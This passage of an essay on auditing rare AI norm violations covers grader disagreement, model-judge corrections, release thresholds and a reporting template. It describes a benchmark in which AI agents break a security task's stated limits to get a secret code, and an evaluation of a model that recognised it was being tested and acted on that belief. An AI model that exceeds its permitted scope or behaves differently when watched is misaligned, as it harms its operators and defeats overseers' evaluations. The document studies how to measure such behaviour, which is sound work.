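The model's contribution cancels, so the human verdict alone determines which rate the method estimates. If each sampled transcript gets one grade from a randomly chosen grader, E[*X*] is the expected-grader rate. For System A, the model's average is 0.887% and the average difference is −0.393 points, so the estimate is 0.494%. If a three-grader panel votes on each sampled transcript instead, the average difference is −0.571 points and the estimate is 0.316%, the majority rate.

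Applying one system's human-minus-model difference to another system fails here too. With System A's difference for single grades, System B's estimated rate would be 0.23% instead of 0.40%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the precision of these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, taking the human label as the truth and its average as the target. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, when the human-graded transcripts are chosen at random from the full set. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a weight, λ. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as their own estimator, which they designed to have the smallest possible variance.

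The choice of method makes a large difference when violations are rare. The table shows the 95% intervals for System A's expected-grader rate with 10,000 single human grades and unlimited model grades.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0.49% ± 0.14 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.49% ± 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.49% ± 0.19 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.49% ± 0.13 |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. The model flags many transcripts that the human grader accepts, and these disagreements add variance. PPI++ reduces the model's weight to about 0.26 and needs about 12% fewer human grades.

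Disagreement between people limits how many human grades any model grader can replace. Even a model that estimated every transcript's *p* exactly could not predict which grader would read it. For System A, such a model could replace at most 36% of the human grades, the same 0.36 that measured how similar two grades of one transcript are.

Other studies also found that model graders often reduce the need for human labels only slightly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on one model's Chatbot Arena comparisons. With each judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction was no more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision on an easier benchmark. By their condition for beating human labels alone, a model must be very accurate when violations are rare. If 0.5% of transcripts are violations, a model that is equally accurate on violations and non-violations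 must be right more than 99.5% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro. In each pair, one model judged the other's answers, and the researchers treated the benchmark's answer key as the truth. Even under idealised conditions, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairs. On a second benchmark that includes images, it never needed fewer.

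High accuracy did not reliably predict which judges would help. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but the correction would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. When fewer than 1% of cases are violations, a model grader that never flags anything is more than 99% accurate. An auditor who chooses a grader by its agreement with people may therefore choose a useless one, and also faces the forced-choice problem that Guerdan and colleagues identified.

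### Testing against a release threshold

A developer may only need to know whether the violation rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn a limit on the true rate, α, into a limit on the share of transcripts that the model grader flags:

ψ + (φ − ψ)α.

They then lower this limit to allow for chance variation in both the model-graded sample and the smaller human-graded one. They do this to cap the probability of approving a system that is actually over the limit.

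Under the earlier release threshold of 0.3%, the model can flag at most 1.07% of System A's transcripts if a violation means a transcript with *p* above one half, and at most 0.877% if it means a transcript that a panel of three would flag. The model flags 0.887%, so with unlimited data System A passes under the first definition and fails under the second.

Feng and colleagues assume that the query and response fully determine whether the response is a failure. The first definition fits this assumption because each transcript has a fixed *p*, but a majority vote of three graders doesn't fit it, because two panels can reach opposite verdicts on the same contested transcript.

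They tested the method on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses. It performed much better when they supplied the judge's exact error rates than when it had to estimate them from human labels. The loss in performance from estimating them would be severe for rare violations. One of their illustrations uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25%, but 100 randomly chosen transcripts from System A would usually contain no majority-flagged violations, and so no data for estimating the model's sensitivity.

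Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce this cost. They treat the label of an "oracle", such as a human expert, as the truth. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and model labels most likely. They also restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the human labels, which prevents implausible estimates when there are few human labels.

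Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that do not group the data. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

The restriction would help little in System A. In a typical sample of 1,000 transcripts with majority votes of three, about three would be violations and the model would wrongly flag about seven others. Shen and colleagues' default calculation would then allow false-flag rates from about 0.5% to 1.1%, a range wider than the violation rate the auditor is trying to estimate.

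### ScopeBench's adjusted rates

*ScopeBench* shows how the choice of reference affects a published audit. It gives AI agents 30 computer-security tasks in which they can find a secret code only by breaking the stated limits of the job, so submitting the code proves a violation. If an agent does not submit the code, a model grader checks the record of the run for violations. Across eight models and 1,440 runs with stated limits, submitted codes proved 227 violations, and the model grader reported another 331.

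The researchers checked the grader against two sets of human labels. For the first, five people reviewed 100 runs and decided by majority vote which were violations. For the second, one expert reviewed another 100 runs in which the agent had not submitted the code. The grader caught every violation in both sets, but its specificity, the share of non-violations it correctly accepted, was 65.4% against the panel's labels and 90.5% against the expert's.

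Most of the grader's low specificity comes from contested runs. The panel's majority accepted 26 runs, but one or two members had objected to 15 of them. Eight of the grader's nine false flags were on those 15. The gap between the two specificities therefore partly reflects how many contested runs each set contained, as well as who judged them.

*ScopeBench* uses the expert's figures for its adjusted rates. For Claude Opus 4.8, submitted codes alone give a violation rate of 9.4%, and adding the grader's reports raises it to 30.0%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, applied to the runs without a submitted code, lowers this to 22.6%. With the panel's specificity instead, the correction would give a negative rate for those runs, and setting it to zero would leave only the proven 9.4%. The same would happen for six of the eight models.

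The expert's specificity was estimated from all eight models' runs together, so the adjustment also assumes that it holds for each model. For Trinity-large-thinking, the grader reported violations in 9.3% of the runs without a submitted code, slightly below the 9.5% expected from false flags alone. The adjustment therefore treats all 16 reports as false. Some could be genuine if the grader makes fewer mistakes on this model than on the others, and only human review of that model's runs could settle this. The researchers present the unadjusted rates as their main result and the adjusted ones as a check on how much grader error might matter.

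### Correcting the human labels too

An auditor could also try to correct errors in human labels before using them as a reference. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, notes that existing corrections generally assume human labels are error-free, and develops a method that uses several annotations of each text to correct human errors. In simulations with such errors, the method had less bias than methods that treated the labels as perfect.

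Like a latent-class model, the method assumes that each text has one true label. Nakamura also assumes that the chance of an error does not depend on the text's content or its true label. Errors caused by tiredness might roughly fit this second assumption, but disagreement about contested transcripts does not, because it is concentrated in transcripts with particular content, such as pushy but truthful sales conversations.

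## Which rate should an audit report?

An audit should report the rate that answers its readers' question. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading AI safety evaluations as biologists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. If a test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein, the cells may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, so the test supports only a claim about the amount. Similarly, a majority vote of three graders supports a claim about what panels of three would decide, but not one about how often customers would feel manipulated.

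### Matching the rate to the question

| Question | Suitable rate | System A |
|---|---|---|
| How often would a qualified reader object? | Expected-grader rate | 0.49% |
| How many transcripts would a review panel of three call violations? | Majority rate, panel of three | 0.32% |
| How often did a checkable event occur, such as a false statement? | Latent-class estimate backed by verification | 0.10%, if only the clear violations contain one |
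| How high could the rate be on a strict reading? | Threshold share with a low cutoff | 1.10%, with a cutoff of 0.25 |

The expected-grader rate answers the question about readers almost by definition. One objection is that it doesn't correspond to a specific set of incidents. A rate of 0.49% suggests 49 incidents in every 10,000 transcripts, but if two graders each listed 49, only about 18 transcripts would be on both lists. A compliance officer who has to refund customers could not tell from the rate which ones to refund.

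The rate counts objections, which are real events. If one grader read each of a million transcripts, there would be about 4,900 objections, but it would be a mistake to call them 4,900 violations. The compliance officer needs a rule that settles each case, such as a panel's vote, and should use the majority rate to forecast the number of refunds.

That forecast is accurate only if the panel sees every transcript. If the panel reviews only the transcripts that one earlier reader flagged, a transcript needs both that reader's flag and a panel majority, which happens with probability *p*(3*p*² − 2*p*³). In System A, the panel would uphold about 16 cases per 10,000 instead of 32, because the first reader passes over most contested transcripts. The auditor therefore has to copy the whole review process, including how cases reach the panel and whether its members discuss them before voting.

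For a checkable event, the main risk is in the transcripts that nobody checks. Suppose every clear violation in System A contains a false statement and no other transcript does. In a sample of 10,000, the auditor could check the 105 transcripts that at least one of three graders flagged and find about ten false statements. If the auditor also checked 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found none, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.3% for all the unflagged transcripts, or about 30 more false statements. When a program can compare every quoted price with the price list, the auditor can check every transcript and needs no model. A latent-class model is useful when checking takes so much work that the auditor can verify only some of the transcripts.

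A cautious ceiling should include every transcript that a substantial minority of graders would call a violation. The any-grader rule is an easy way to approximate this, but it isn't a strict upper limit because it misses contested transcripts that no panel member flags. It also counts transcripts flagged by mistake. An auditor who uses the rule should keep the panel size fixed and have new graders read the flagged transcripts.

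The opposite rule, flagging a case only when it fails every one of several grading runs, suits a team with too many false alarms. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, adopted this rule for the model graders that monitor its output. The company also changed some of the grading models and softened the grading instructions. After these changes, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the graders still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures.

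These results show that the new system saves analysts' time, but not how much the unanimity rule contributed, because the three changes were introduced at the same time. The system's median flag rate of 0.04% on a synthetic benchmark is not an estimate of how often the products fail, partly because a unanimity rule can miss borderline cases.

### Does a contested transcript have a true verdict?

The choice between these rates depends partly on what disagreement means. On one view, each transcript has a single correct verdict and disagreement is error. Pinterest's approach comes close to this because it treats departures from the written policy as mistakes. The best argument for this view is accountability, since a developer can hardly comply with a norm that changes with the reader. Dobi and colleagues also provide some evidence for it by comparing reviewers' verdicts with labels that policy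 experts had settled. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three reviewers beat a single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 percentage points on F1, so some of the reviewers' disagreement was error by the experts' standard.

The objection is that a policy may not settle every case, and a norm taught only by examples settles even fewer. A defender can reply that rulings gradually fill the gaps. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed items that the model grader repeatedly marks as violations. They sort these items into false detections, new kinds of threat and cases where the policy is ambiguous, and the ambiguous cases lead to clarifications of the policy.

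But a ruling may change the norm instead of clarifying what it already required. The team periodically relabels past content to keep its figures comparable, so a later ruling could change the rate for last March even though people saw the same content that month.

Singh and colleagues hold instead that when experts persistently disagree, the ambiguity is often in the concept, and the spread of judgements is the truth about the item. On this view, calling a transcript acceptable when 30% of careful graders object leaves out their disagreement, which is a fact about the transcript. They recommend collecting several people's labels by default for contested judgements, including those about safety.

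Some of the spread in graders' verdicts comes from mistakes. Even if regrading removes most of them, graders will still disagree about some cases, so a developer deciding whether to release a system still needs a cutoff.

The evidence from training classifiers does not settle which rate an audit should report either. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained classifiers on HateXplain, soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive". The soft-label classifier was less confident when it got these posts wrong, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.71 for one trained on majority labels. That is an advantage for a classifier, but an auditor has to decide which rate to estimate.

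A third position treats the choice of rate as a collective decision about whose judgement counts. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, to AI development. They point out that the people a system affects are usually not its annotators, yet may have views on which labels to use and whose labels to trust. The argument for this position is that any rule for combining verdicts gives some people more influence than others, so someone is already deciding whose judgement counts, often without saying so.

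One objection is that a vote cannot change facts, such as whether a price is false. Another is that somebody has to choose the people who choose the graders. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group gets. They accept that their formal framework cannot replace identifying marginalised groups. People could still dispute who sits on the council, but they could also dispute a developer's choice of graders, which outsiders may never see.

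The objection about facts does limit where the position applies, because a price list shows which verdicts about prices are wrong. The sales norm has no comparable reference, so someone has to decide whose reading of it counts, and the expected-grader rate then describes how the chosen people judge.

### Who should be allowed to grade?

Suppose System A's grader pool consists of sales staff and customers. The two groups don't differ on clear violations or clean transcripts, but sales staff flag 20% of contested transcripts and customers flag 60%. If three quarters of the pool are sales staff, a contested transcript again has a *p* of 0.30.

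| Grader pool | *p* of a contested transcript | Expected-grader rate | Majority rate, panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff only | 0.20 | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Three quarters sales staff | 0.30 | 0.49% | 0.32% |
| Half sales staff | 0.40 | 0.59% | 0.45% |
| Customers only | 0.60 | 0.79% | 0.75% |

The rate depends on the auditor's choice of graders as well as on the system, and no method of combining verdicts removes that dependence. It is a serious defect only if the auditor hides the grader pool or changes it between audits. Customers would object to 0.79% of transcripts and sales staff to 0.39%. Both figures are true, and together they are more informative than the combined rate of 0.49%. Reporting both also lets readers easily recalculate the combined rate with different weights.

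The pool of graders should fit the norm's purpose. Diagnosing melanoma takes years of training, so adding patients to a panel of pathologists would not improve the diagnosis. But a norm against manipulating customers exists to protect them, and its pool should include customers because they may recognise pressure that sales staff regard as normal.

Muhumuza and colleagues make a similar argument about hate speech. They recommend that members of the communities a post targets help judge it, and cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who argue that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the raters. They also warn of harm to these graders, who would repeatedly read slurs and threats against their own communities. They ask for at least fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental-health support. An auditor who follows this recommendation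 still has to decide who can speak for a community, and its members may disagree.

### Current practice

A platform can keep its violation rate tied to one definition, as Pinterest's system does. Dobi and colleagues count views instead of items, so an item seen by a million people counts far more than one seen by ten. A model labels the sampled items using a policy description and instructions that experts have reviewed.

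Before the team launches a metric, the model grader must perform well enough on a gold set (items that policy experts have labelled). The measured rate must also be close enough to the rate from a majority vote of three people. After launch, people check a random subsample of the daily items, and the team periodically retests the grader on refreshed gold sets. The team also records which versions of the policy, instructions and model produced each figure, so that it can trace a sudden change to its cause.

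The team normally reports the model grader's rate without correction. It applies the Rogan-Gladen formula when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. The model grader in the worked example would far exceed the first limit. Its false-flag rate on System A, judged against a majority vote of three, is 0.69%, more than three quarters of its measured rate of 0.89%.

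In many policy areas, Dobi and colleagues find that daily changes in the measured rate come less from sampling error than from shifts in topics and in the quality of labelling decisions, including those on ambiguous cases. Labelling more items does not fix this, so they work on the instructions and have people check more labels. Because Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential, outsiders cannot see how much labelling decisions affect those rates.

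AI developers more often test a model on prompts written for the purpose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report such tests. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. For a given input, the evaluator is essentially asking, "did the model do the right thing?" Qualified people answer that question differently for a contested transcript, so a claim that one model is safer than another also depends on whose answers the evaluation records.

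Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide that accompanies a grant programme, advises researchers to define precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, calibrate model graders against experts' labels, report how well they agree, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also recommends involving experts, particularly in borderline cases.

Some of this advice needs adapting for an audit of rare violations in ordinary traffic. The auditor should report the share of flags that a second grader confirms rather than raw agreement, which is nearly always high when violations are rare. Anthropic's advice to avoid ambiguous items makes sense for writing test prompts, but an auditor who dropped ambiguous transcripts from a random sample would remove much of what the audit is meant to measure. The guide's rough minimum of 1,000 items for simple tests would also be too small,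 since grading 1,000 transcripts from System A once each would produce about five flags.

Anthropic's suggestion to score each dimension separately is especially useful for contested transcripts. The auditor could ask whether the assistant said anything false and whether it pressed for a quick purchase, instead of asking whether it manipulated the customer. Graders who disagree about the norm may agree on both answers. The auditor can then report how often each behaviour occurred, and the norm's owner can decide whether pressure without falsehood is a violation.

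### A reporting template

Suppose 20 graders, drawn at random from the mixed pool of sales staff and customers, share the grading of 10,000 transcripts from System A. The auditor might report a typical result as follows.

| Item | Entry for System A |
|---|---|
| Question | How often would a qualified reader object? |
| Norm | Manipulating customers, as taught by a fixed set of marked cases |
| Main definition, fixed in advance | Expected-grader rate |
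| Other definitions, fixed in advance | Majority rate and any-grader rate, panel of three |
| Transcripts | 10,000, drawn at random from all output |
| Grader pool | Three quarters sales staff, one quarter customers |
| Graders | 20, drawn at random from the pool |
| Panel size | Three per transcript, assigned at random, no discussion |
| Transcripts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 flags | 9,895, 73, 21 and 11 |
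| Expected-grader rate | 0.49% (95% interval 0.36% to 0.63%) |
| Majority rate | 0.32% (0.16% to 0.47%) |
| Any-grader rate | 1.05% (0.81% to 1.29%) |

The intervals allow for chance in the selection of both transcripts and graders. As before, graders' personal rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The intervals also assume that graders differ in strictness only on contested transcripts. For those, the chance of a majority flag rises by 6*p*(1 − *p*), or 1.26 points, for each one-point rise in *p*. Differences between graders therefore have 1.26 times as much effect on the majority rate as on the expected-grader rate, and the variance of the majority rate is

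0.056² + 1.26² × 0.2²/20 = 0.0063.

The standard error is about 0.08 points, compared with 0.056 without the grader term.

A developer that sets a release limit also has to specify which rate it applies to. If the expected-grader rate must be below 0.3%, System A fails, because the whole interval for that rate lies above the limit. If the share of transcripts with an objection upheld by a panel of three must be below 0.3%, the audit is inconclusive, because the interval for that share includes the limit.

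With the vote counts, readers can apply a different rule without repeating the audit. They can divide the 148 flags by the 30,000 grades to get the expected-grader rate, or count the 11 transcripts that all three graders flagged. They can't do this with a single figure based on a cutoff. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a figure from the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief. Anthropic reported that 43% scored 6 or higher.

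Scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the model may have recognised a test without acting on it. The 43% therefore does not show how often the model recognised a test, and cheema argues that the card leaves this unclear. Reporting the number of transcripts at each score would show how much the rate depends on the cutoff.

Fixing the definition in advance prevents the auditor from choosing whichever rule gives the preferred result. Otherwise, an auditor who wanted System A to pass the 0.3% limit could require unanimity and report 0.11%.

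The same applies to decisions about graders and transcripts. If the auditor dismissed the five strictest of the 20 graders after seeing their verdicts, the expected-grader rate would fall from 0.49% to about 0.41%, assuming personal rates follow a bell curve. Clarifying the norm halfway through would also change the estimand, because later grades would follow a different standard. If a clarification is unavoidable, the auditor should regrade the earlier transcripts or report the two periods separately.

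The auditor can still calculate other rates afterwards, as long as the report labels them as later additions. An auditor who fixes everything in advance can still choose lenient graders, so readers also need to know who the graders were and how the auditor recruited them.
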